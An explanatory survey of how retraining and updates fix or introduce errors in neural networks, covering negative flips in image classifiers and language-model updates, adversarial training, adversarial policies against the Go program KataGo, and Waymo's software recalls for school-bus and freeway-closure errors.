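Doubling the weight of known good cases did not reliably help. On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, it raised the average error from 41.06% to 45.47% and the flip rate from 7.77% to 11.07%. Those networks had all started from weights trained on ImageNet, so a shared starting point didn't prevent flips, and neither did fine-tuning the old version's own weights. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) proposed protecting the margin, which is how far the right category's score exceeds the others.

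Many negative flips are probably not errors that people would find absurd. Yan and colleagues found that the flips tended to occur on pictures the networks were already uncertain about, although uncertainty did not cleanly separate these pictures from the rest.

The ImageNet panel also reviewed a second, more accurate network, Greedy Soups, which corrected 209 of the first network's mistakes but made 170 apparent mistakes where the first had been right. The reviewers decided that 92 of the 198 answers they had not seen before were not mistakes, so at least 78 of the 170 were real. Major mistakes still fell, from 155 for the first network to about 89 for Greedy Soups, or 35.7% of its remaining 249 mistakes. The comparison is between two different networks, so it shows the effect of a general upgrade but not the effect of training a network on one known failure.

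### Updates of language models

The measurement is harder for language models because the same model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. Xu and Wu therefore asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 900 questions, 50 times each, in *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026). They counted a question as reliably worse if the share of correct answers showed a statistically significant drop of at least 20 percentage points.

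From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the average score rose on all three sets of questions. On difficult mathematics it rose by 7.3 points, with performance reliably better on 17% of the questions and reliably worse on 6%. In every comparison where the average improved, performance got reliably worse on between 4.4% and 8.3% of the questions. Xu and Wu shuffled the version labels to see what chance alone would produce, and found reliable declines on essentially none of the questions.

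Some of the losses were in formatting. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 at following detailed instructions under strict marking, but only 0.04 points lower when the marking tolerated small differences in layout. Those differences could still break a program that reads the model's output.

Asking each question only once would not have reliably shown where performance got worse. In a random draw of one answer per question, 175 answers appeared to change from right to wrong across the nine comparisons, but only 87 of those were on questions where performance had reliably worsened. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) addresses this problem with a statistic from clinical psychology that tests whether a patient's change in score is larger than the measurement error.

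Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models often failed, including university-level knowledge and olympiad mathematics. Their results show that updates introduce new errors, but not that these are errors no person would make. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, come closer to showing this with GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one problem, a teacher gives five classes every weekday and eight on Saturday, each with 15 students who pay $15. The older Qwen2.5 model gave the correct weekly income, $7,425. Its successor, Qwen3, answered $2,925, which is the total if the weekday classes are counted for only one day.

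Such losses were rare in that update, where Qwen3 failed 2.6% of the GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5 had solved. The highest figure among the five updates was 23.6%, for a Mistral model whose average had improved by 12.7 points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the five updates lost between 24.7% and 29.3% of the previously correct answers. Some of the lost answers were presumably lucky guesses.

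These percentages are not directly comparable with those for image networks, because Sheng and Lu divide by the cases the old version got right, not by all cases. For Qwen on MMLU-Pro, 365 flips in 3,000 questions is a rate of 29% by their definition and 12% by the other. The models were also small, with seven to nine billion weights, and the researchers had switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning.

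Updating a commercial model can also introduce errors on narrow tasks. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) measured how well models judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was better on average than version 3.1 but misjudged 5.7% of the cases the older version had judged correctly.

One possible safeguard is to keep the old model and send it the requests on which the new one seems most likely to have got worse. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of requests in three tests. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, stayed the same in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model got some requests wrong that the new one had got right. They chose the signals for identifying risky requests after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose them beforehand might do worse.

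### Adversarial images and adversarial training

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered to make a network fail. The change is usually so slight that a person would still recognise the object. The attacker uses gradients, as training does, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels to raise the loss.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual attack on classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories such as frogs and trucks. The attack makes a small random change to the picture, then repeatedly moves each pixel value by a fixed amount in whichever direction raises the loss. It keeps every value within 8/255 of the original, or about 3% of the full range.

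Adversarial training runs this attack on the training pictures and trains the network on the altered versions. It looks for weights that minimise

average over all examples of (the largest loss that any allowed alteration can cause)

In practice, the attack finds only a rough maximum. With ten attack steps, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual. Developers of Go programs have used the same idea, with opponents instead of altered pictures.

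Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a network still classifies correctly under a standard set of attacks. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% on CIFAR-10 after training on 300 million computer-generated pictures. They predicted from smaller runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% however much data and computation went into training. Matching human performance with these methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

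In a small test with pictures altered to fool the best network, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people were about 90% accurate. The alterations had changed roughly a tenth of the pictures so much that the original label no longer fitted. The benchmark therefore counts some reasonable answers as mistakes, as ImageNet did, and the gap between the network and people was closer to 16 points than to the 26 it would be if people scored 100%.

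### Whether robustness costs accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on unaltered pictures. The networks came from RobustBench, a public ranking whose newest entries date from 2024. The results below are for the most robust network on each set of pictures.

| Pictures | Robust accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network on unaltered pictures |
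|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The attacks on ImageNet could change each pixel only half as much as those on CIFAR-10.

Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that accuracy and robustness inherently conflict, so better training could not remove the trade-off entirely. Pang and colleagues replied in 2022 that the two could be reconciled under a suitable definition of robustness. Bunzel measured the loss so far but did not settle the theoretical question.

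The last column of the table exaggerates that loss of accuracy, because the best ordinary networks also differ in design and training data. The cleanest comparison is on ImageNet, where Bunzel found an ordinary counterpart of the same design for each of the 30 robust networks. On average, the robust networks were 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures, so they made 850 more errors per 10,000 pictures. One of the 30 was 0.39 points more accurate than its counterpart.

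The average accuracy of robust ImageNet networks on unaltered pictures has also risen, from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024, although their designs changed too, which may explain part of the rise. So far, adversarial training has typically caused a substantial loss of accuracy on unaltered pictures, but the single exception and the steady improvement suggest that the loss need not stay this large.

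Adversarial training also prepares a network only for the kinds of alteration that the attack searches through. A person can easily recognise a picture with unusual colours, but *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which shifting hue and saturation reduced image networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reports an experiment in which researchers pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room, a change that a limit of 3% per pixel would not cover. The network sometimes missed the elephant and sometimes mistook a chair across the room for a couch.

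Resistance to small alterations doesn't seem to make networks classify as people do, either. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found this in a study of 21 adversarially trained ImageNet networks.

An updated network can fail to withstand attack on an input where the old version succeeded. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) calls such an input a "robustness negative flip." An attacker can save failed attacks and retry them after each update.

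## Three attempts to train one blunder out of a Go program

Go is an easier setting for adversarial training than photographs, because an attacker can only place stones or pass, while a picture can be altered in countless ways. The best programs are also far stronger than any person, and making them harder to exploit need not make them weaker, because a perfect player would withstand every attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) chose Go partly for these reasons. They tested three ways to remove one blunder from a program, and none worked completely.

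### Groups, liberties and capture

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A lone stone in the middle of the board has four. When the opponent fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and the game ends when both pass. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

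The blunder occurs in a race between two groups. Black has formed a ring around some white stones, and White has surrounded the ring from outside. Suppose White needs three more moves to capture the ring, Black needs two to capture the stones inside it, and it is Black's turn. Black can play elsewhere once and still capture the white stones first, which gives the ring new liberties. If Black plays elsewhere twice, White needs only one more move while Black still needs two, and Black loses the ring.

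### How KataGo chooses a move

These experiments use KataGo, an open-source Go program that David Wu published in 2019. Its neural network has two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning from the current position.

Before each move, KataGo also searches ahead. It follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position it has not yet examined, where the network estimates the chance of winning. The program averages this estimate into the value of each move along the way. Each such pass is called a visit, and more visits mean a deeper search. KataGo trains by playing games against itself, which is called self-play. Training adjusts the policy output towards the moves rated highly in the search and the value output towards the results of the games.

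Search can correct a bad estimate, but only if it runs long enough. Suppose KataGo is considering a move that loses the ring. Out of 4,096 visits, 4,086 end in positions that the network wrongly rates as a 99% chance of winning, and 10 reach the capture, where the chance is zero. The average is 4,086 × 0.99 / 4,096, or 98.8%, so the losing move still looks excellent. Further visits gradually shift towards the opponent's best replies and lower the average, but this may take a very long search.

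### A passing exploit that one rule closed

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second network, the adversary, to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights. The adversary learned from its own moves in games against KataGo and faced stronger versions as it improved.

Their first adversary exploited a scoring rule that is common in computer Go. Under this rule, an area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones, not even doomed ones that human players would agree to remove. The adversary left such stones in KataGo's territory and secured a smaller corner for itself. When KataGo passed too early, the adversary passed as well and won on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training took only 0.13% as much computation as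 KataGo's.

Wang and colleagues fixed this with a hard-coded rule that let KataGo pass only when all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory that the opponent could never take. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. With 2,048 visits per move, the patched program won 461 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one, so the rule weakened it only slightly. The rule blocked any premature pass, left other play almost unchanged and did not alter the network's weights.

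The rule against unsafe passes worked because a programmer could state exactly when a pass is safe. The next exploit used ordinary moves, and no simple rule blocked it.

### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues trained another adversary against the patched version of KataGo, and it learned to exploit the blunder, which involves a ring of stones. The adversary builds a small group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. For most of these games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99%, and the estimate often collapses just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

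KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it makes 4,096 visits per move. But the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program at that setting, and 95.7% against the version with the passing rule. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo made ten million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The adversary is otherwise a poor player. When the researchers put it on a public Go server for a month, even novices could beat it. It therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

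People can also learn the strategy. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually any opponent. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several leading Go programs, so the flaw is not unique to KataGo.

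This is stronger evidence than the missed hip fracture of an error no person would make, because people played the adversary and beat it. Their wins show that the adversary is weak, but not that they would have saved the ring in the positions where KataGo lost it. Tseng and colleagues argue that amateurs would save it virtually every time, since the stones inside the ring have few liberties and no means of defence. That seems right, although it is an expert judgement rather than a measured rate.

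The flaw hardly affected KataGo's ordinary results. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program for about three years, apparently without anyone finding it.

### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-made positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. Go players found more such positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. Most training games stayed ordinary to preserve KataGo's general strength.

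This worked against the known attack. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the May 2023 network beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without search. With 32 visits per move, it won all 50 games.

But Tseng and colleagues report that fine-tuning the adversary in turn raised its win rate from 0% back to 92%, using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. They don't state the search setting with the 92% figure, although their detailed results show that the win rate depends heavily on how deeply KataGo searches.

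| KataGo network | Cyclic attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, before the defence | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | First adapted version | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Second adapted version | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Second adapted version | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Version with a bigger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Version with a bigger ring | 65,536 | 56% |

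Each correction worked against the attack it targeted. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attack on the December network to the training data. By May, that attack's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the first adapted version of the attack for the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 chip, producing an attack with a larger, oblong ring. It beat the May network 75% of the time at the same search setting.

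By the three tests, the training was reliable but not general. KataGo learned to handle the versions of the attack it had trained on but still lost to others. A person would answer them all the same way, by capturing the stones inside the ring in time.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for attacks that did not involve a ring. They took an early version of the adversary, from before it learned the cyclic strategy, and fine-tuned it against KataGo's December 2023 network. The resulting adversary won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, though KataGo is already superhuman at 64. Its training used 6% as much computation as KataGo's.

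The adversary exploits a move by which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. Normally, KataGo could then recapture one stone, but here that would repeat an earlier whole-board position, which the rules forbid. The adversary uses this to rescue a group that had seemed lost. The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives an input that marks such forbidden moves. Even if the recapture were legal, giving up the stones would not help KataGo, and a person would not do it.

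This weakness probably existed before the training against rings, because Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions. If so, it differs from the negative flips that retraining introduces in image classifiers. After Wu added examples to the training data, the gift attack won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Retraining clearly succeeded here, but it is unknown whether a newly trained adversary could find another version of the gift.

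### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer had responded to each attack after someone found it. Tseng and colleagues instead tried to find and correct many variants of the attack before releasing a program. In each of nine rounds, they fine-tuned KataGo against the latest adversary, then fine-tuned the adversary against the improved KataGo.

During the defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. The self-play games acted as replay, which helped preserve its ordinary skill. In each round, KataGo soon won more than 95% of games against that round's adversary at 256 visits, but it rarely reached 100%, even though these adversaries played badly. It also kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds, so it was not simply forgetting one defence while learning the next.

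The researchers then trained a final adversary that they had not used in any defence round. It won 59% of games against the final KataGo at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536 visits. It still used a ring, this time with a very small group inside.

In a second test, closer to what an outside attacker would face, the researchers trained a new adversary against only the final program, without access to earlier versions. Trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, it won 81% of games at 512 visits. It also found a cyclic attack, which suggests that the nine rounds had covered only some of the possible variants.

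After the extra training, the defended program was weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, it lost 66% of its games to the KataGo version it had started from. It was still superhuman, and the researchers had knowingly accepted some loss of strength. They had also switched off several features of KataGo's usual self-play to simplify the work, so training against the adversaries may not explain all of the loss.

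### Testing whether the architecture was to blame

All the programs known to be vulnerable probably used convolutional networks, though the designs of two are not public. A convolutional layer combines information from neighbouring points, so information about distant stones must pass through several layers. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups.

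A reader of the researchers' earlier post, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, also suspected that further training would keep "simply moving the vulnerability around, like squeezing a balloon".

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a vision transformer to play Go from scratch through self-play. This kind of network divides the board into small patches and lets each patch use information from every other patch directly. Their program reached roughly the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits.

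The new program lost 78% of games to a fine-tuned cyclic adversary, even at 65,536 visits. The original adversary loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer, but it still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. Even that low win rate suggests that the new program shares a weakness with the earlier one.

The clearest demonstration used two positions on an 11 × 11 board that differed by one stone. In the first, White had a ring but Black was winning. At 512 visits, the transformer wrongly gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. In the second, the changed stone broke the ring, and the estimate dropped to 1.7%, correctly favouring Black. The board was small enough that distance alone probably doesn't explain the error. With 2,048 visits, the estimate for the first position fell to 6.5%, also correctly favouring Black.

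After these results appeared, the reader who had blamed convolutions conceded the point in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' post about the three defences. The experiment shows that replacing convolutions with a transformer is not enough to solve the problem, though a much deeper transformer or some other design might.

### What the networks fail to learn

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent the cyclic shape, a feature that amateurs learn easily. Training on examples alone did not fix this, even when recognising the shape decided who won.

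Wang and colleagues had looked for signs of the problem inside KataGo by comparing the network's internal signals on two nearly identical positions, one with a ring and one without. The signals were fairly similar until layer 26, where a few channels (separate sets of signals covering the whole board) differed sharply. Training against the cyclic attack changed those same channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that retraining acted on something relevant to the blunder, but it does not identify weights that a developer could safely edit by hand.

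The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same strength and weaknesses. If neither side can attack a ring, neither loses games by failing to defend one, so training does little to correct the error. The network may learn a way of judging groups that works in nearly all of its own games but fails badly on rings.

This explanation fits the evidence, but the researchers reached it mainly by ruling out convolutions. They did not train a comparable program without self-play, and they acknowledge that the cause could be deep learning in general. Self-play also can't fully explain why the weakness survived nine rounds against outside opponents, unless those opponents were too few or too similar.

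### The flying dagger

Retraining worked better on an error in the opening. The "flying dagger" is a notoriously difficult sequence of moves in a corner of the board, and early versions of KataGo played it badly. The developers corrected this by starting some self-play games from positions in the sequence. KataGo now starts about 14% of its self-play games from a wider collection of unusual positions, including these.

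Tseng and colleagues did not have that collection when they trained their transformer. In a game against the professional Ryan Li, the program misplayed the flying dagger, fell well behind and lost. Li agreed to avoid the sequence in a second game, and the program won. It also beat another professional, Yilun Yang.

One lost game is weak evidence, but the program trained without the extra positions showed the same weakness as early KataGo. It therefore seems likely that adding those positions corrected KataGo. The flying dagger is also hard for people, so misplaying it is an error a person could also make.

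The cyclic attack may be harder to train out because its positions vary more. The flying dagger always begins with the same moves in a corner, so a developer can collect the main continuations. A ring can appear in many places and sizes, with different stones inside, and an adversary can search for the versions that training missed.

### Higher costs for the attacker

None of the defences stopped every attack, but they made attacks harder, especially when the program searched deeply. Against the program from the nine rounds, the new adversary's win rate fell from 81% at 512 visits to 4% at 4,096. The win rate of another adversary, trained from a later starting point, fell from 91% to 5%. Before any defence, the original attack had still won most games at ten million visits.

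Pelrine also found some of the later attacks harder to copy. The second adapted version took more than 20 attempts against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but the version with a bigger ring succeeded on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits.

Over the nine rounds, training the program to resist known attacks took 282 GPU-days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. A developer preparing for unknown attacks has to do both. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of generating varied attacks might eventually make full protection possible. They also propose training methods that generalise better from each example, and programs that keep learning while someone is trying to exploit them.

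Wang and colleagues also thought that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo might take too much computation to be practical. The later results don't show whether this is true. The big-ring attack took only 293 GPU-days of further training, but it started from an earlier adversary that had already taken 3,378 GPU-days to train.

### KataGo and related research in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has returned to the design of the network. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) describes ResTNet, which alternates transformer and convolutional blocks. It raised the win rate in 19 × 19 Go from 53.6% to 60.9%, and its developers report progress on circular patterns. Tseng and colleagues, discussing an earlier paper on ResTNet, describe it as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable to some cyclic positions.

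KataGo itself has now moved to transformers. According to its training site, the first official release to support them came out in July 2026, and the project began switching its self-play to them in late August. The new networks are stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. In September, the developers wrote that training problems were probably still holding the networks back and that they expected further gains.

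The updates include no results against cyclic attacks. The earlier transformer's losses are a reason not to assume the new networks are safe, but that program was much weaker and was not trained on cyclic positions. Measuring how much of the weakness remains would require training a new adversary against the current networks and testing it at several search depths.

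## Waymo's software recalls and the driving errors that recurred

An adversary had to search for KataGo's worst blunder, but a large fleet of driverless cars drives enough miles for its rare errors to show up in normal use. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American metropolitan areas and has a much better crash record than human drivers. Since September 2025, however, its cars have driven past stopped school buses and into closed freeway lanes, and both errors recurred after Waymo updated the software to prevent them.

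### The average record

Waymo compares its cars' crash rate with an estimate of how often average human drivers would crash over the same distance in the same areas. The comparison includes only miles without a human driver and counts crashes regardless of fault. By the end of June 2026, the cars had covered about 271 million such miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than the human estimate, or 55 fewer, which implies about 58 expected crashes and 3 actual ones. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, or 841 fewer.

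The peer-reviewed evidence covers fewer miles. In 2025, Kusano and colleagues compared eleven types of crash over 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), they found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo summarises the results as 96% fewer intersection crashes with injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

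Other researchers have used insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. The human benchmark includes many old cars, which might make Waymo look better than it is. Compared with recent models that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

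An independent study gave a somewhat less favourable result. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers overall, but a higher rate than them in Austin.

Critics also question how much can be concluded from Waymo's safety record. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmarks are for surface streets, so they show little about freeways. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison with human drivers. At the national rate of about one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the distance Waymo has covered.

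Still, several methods point the same way, and the reduction in injuries on city streets looks real.

### Driving past stopped school buses

American drivers must normally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and stopped beside such a bus. It then drove around the front and down the other side, passing close to children who were getting off.

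The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that the fleet was driving about two million miles a week and concluded that similar incidents had very likely already happened.

Waymo's engineers found a fault by then or soon afterwards. The company explained it in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a safety defect report to NHTSA. Waymo's driving system has features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. While waiting for a school bus, the system sometimes classified the car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way.

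Those features were not new, but the error appeared only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. After that change, an older part of the system failed in a situation it had apparently handled before. This resembles a negative flip in an updated image classifier.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized clearing the way for other vehicles over waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December. A recall of this kind is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and no car has to go back to a workshop.

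The Austin school district had meanwhile documented 19 illegal passes and asked Waymo to stop driving while students were being picked up or dropped off. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service and said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

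The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the district had documented 23 of them (Education Week, 2026). The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry, which covers incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with recall query RQ26006 to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes NHTSA as saying that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

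The fix didn't end the violations, but it may still have reduced them, even though "a majority" came after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo finished replacing it. If NHTSA's count runs to early November 2026, it covers about 40 school weeks after the fix, excluding ten weeks of summer holiday. If the weekly rate had stayed the same, about four fifths of the incidents would have come after the fix. If only slightly more than half did, the rate fell by about three quarters. NHTSA has not published the total, so outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth.

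The later incidents may also have had other causes. *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) describes one in which a remote assistant in Michigan misidentified a school bus. Changing the driving software alone would not have corrected this human error.

### Driving into closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall in June.

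According to the amended recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned closures and let remote staff help more. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June.

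The error recurred more than three months later. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In one case, three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101. The Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) dates that incident to 5 November. Another Waymo car tried to pass highway police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

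California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The department said Waymo's cars had repeatedly entered construction zones despite earlier corrective actions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped all freeway driving. It had offered freeway trips in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

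Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. One covered the closed-lane incidents, for which Waymo was still developing a remedy. The other covered intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo had completed the update for the traffic-direction fault on 6 November and knew of no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents.

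### Taking away the ability to make the error

Waymo has also responded to errors by keeping its cars out of situations where the errors occur. On 20 April 2026, an empty car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The system detected that the water might be impassable and the car slowed down, but it drove on. That day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a higher risk of such floods, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo described these restrictions as an interim remedy while it developed a final one.

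| Recall filed | Cars | Error | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Driving on before a school bus has finished loading or unloading | New software |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | No driving where and when such floods are likely, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entering freeway construction zones | No freeway driving, then new software and other measures |
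| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entering closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, with a software remedy to follow |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failing to stay stopped for an officer directing traffic | New software |

Withdrawing a capability is the most dependable of these remedies, since a car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane. But it works only if someone can recognise the risky situation beforehand, as with excluding certain patients from an AI reading. That is easy for freeways, harder for floods and probably impossible for an officer who steps into an intersection. Withdrawal also takes a service away from riders and doesn't train the system to avoid the error.

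### What Waymo has disclosed about causes

Waymo's driving system combines learned networks with parts that people wrote. The recall reports describe the faults in terms of what the system recognised and which goal it prioritised, but they don't identify which part failed. In the reports for the school bus, flood and June freeway recalls, the field for describing the cause is blank.

The school-bus report comes closest to an explanation because it traces the error to a change in prediction that set off an older feature, but it doesn't specify whether the change involved retraining a network, or whether the fix altered learned weights, a hand-written rule or the balance between two scores. Waymo attributes the construction-zone errors to giving too much priority to other hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Engineers might be able to fix the error with a rule if the car recognised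 the zone and drove in anyway, but if it failed to recognise the zone, a network that reads cones and signs might need more training examples.

The recalls show that a company can correct a rare error, test the correction and still see similar errors afterwards, even with direct access to its software, detailed recordings and thousands of cars. They are not evidence that retraining failed.

The Waymo cases are also weaker evidence than the Go games that neural networks make errors no person would make. People illegally pass school buses too. Waymo's safety board considered how often they do before it decided on the recall, but the reports don't give that rate. Human drivers who pass a school bus are often distracted or impatient, though, and few would stop for one and then drive on to get out of its way. It would also be very strange for seven human drivers in one day to steer between cones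 into an active work zone, but nobody has measured how often people make that mistake.

### How many clean encounters would confirm a fix

A rare error is hard to test for because a system that still has it will usually behave correctly. Suppose a car wrongly passes a stopped school bus with probability p at each encounter, and the encounters are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n encounters is

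(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. With any higher failure rate, a clean record would be even less likely. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 encounters without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. At that rate, a fleet that met 2,000 stopped buses a week would illegally pass about two of them.

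Waymo doesn't report how many stopped buses its cars meet, but the same rule can be applied to miles. The 12 known citations fell between 25 September and 14 November 2025. At two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 14 million miles in that time, or about 1.2 million miles per citation.

Waymo said on 5 December that it believed its fixes were sufficient. It had finished installing them 18 days earlier, and its cars had driven about 5 million miles since. Even with no citations in that time, the upper bound on the citation rate would have been 3 per 5 million miles, or one per 1.7 million, so the error could still have been about 70% as common as before. Waymo had other evidence because it validated the fix before installing it, but its record on the road could not yet have shown much.

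To show that the fix had cut the rate to a tenth, or one citation per 12 million miles, Waymo would have needed to drive 3 × 12 = 36 million miles without a citation. At the same pace, that would have taken 18 weeks, until late March 2026, or longer if school holidays don't count.

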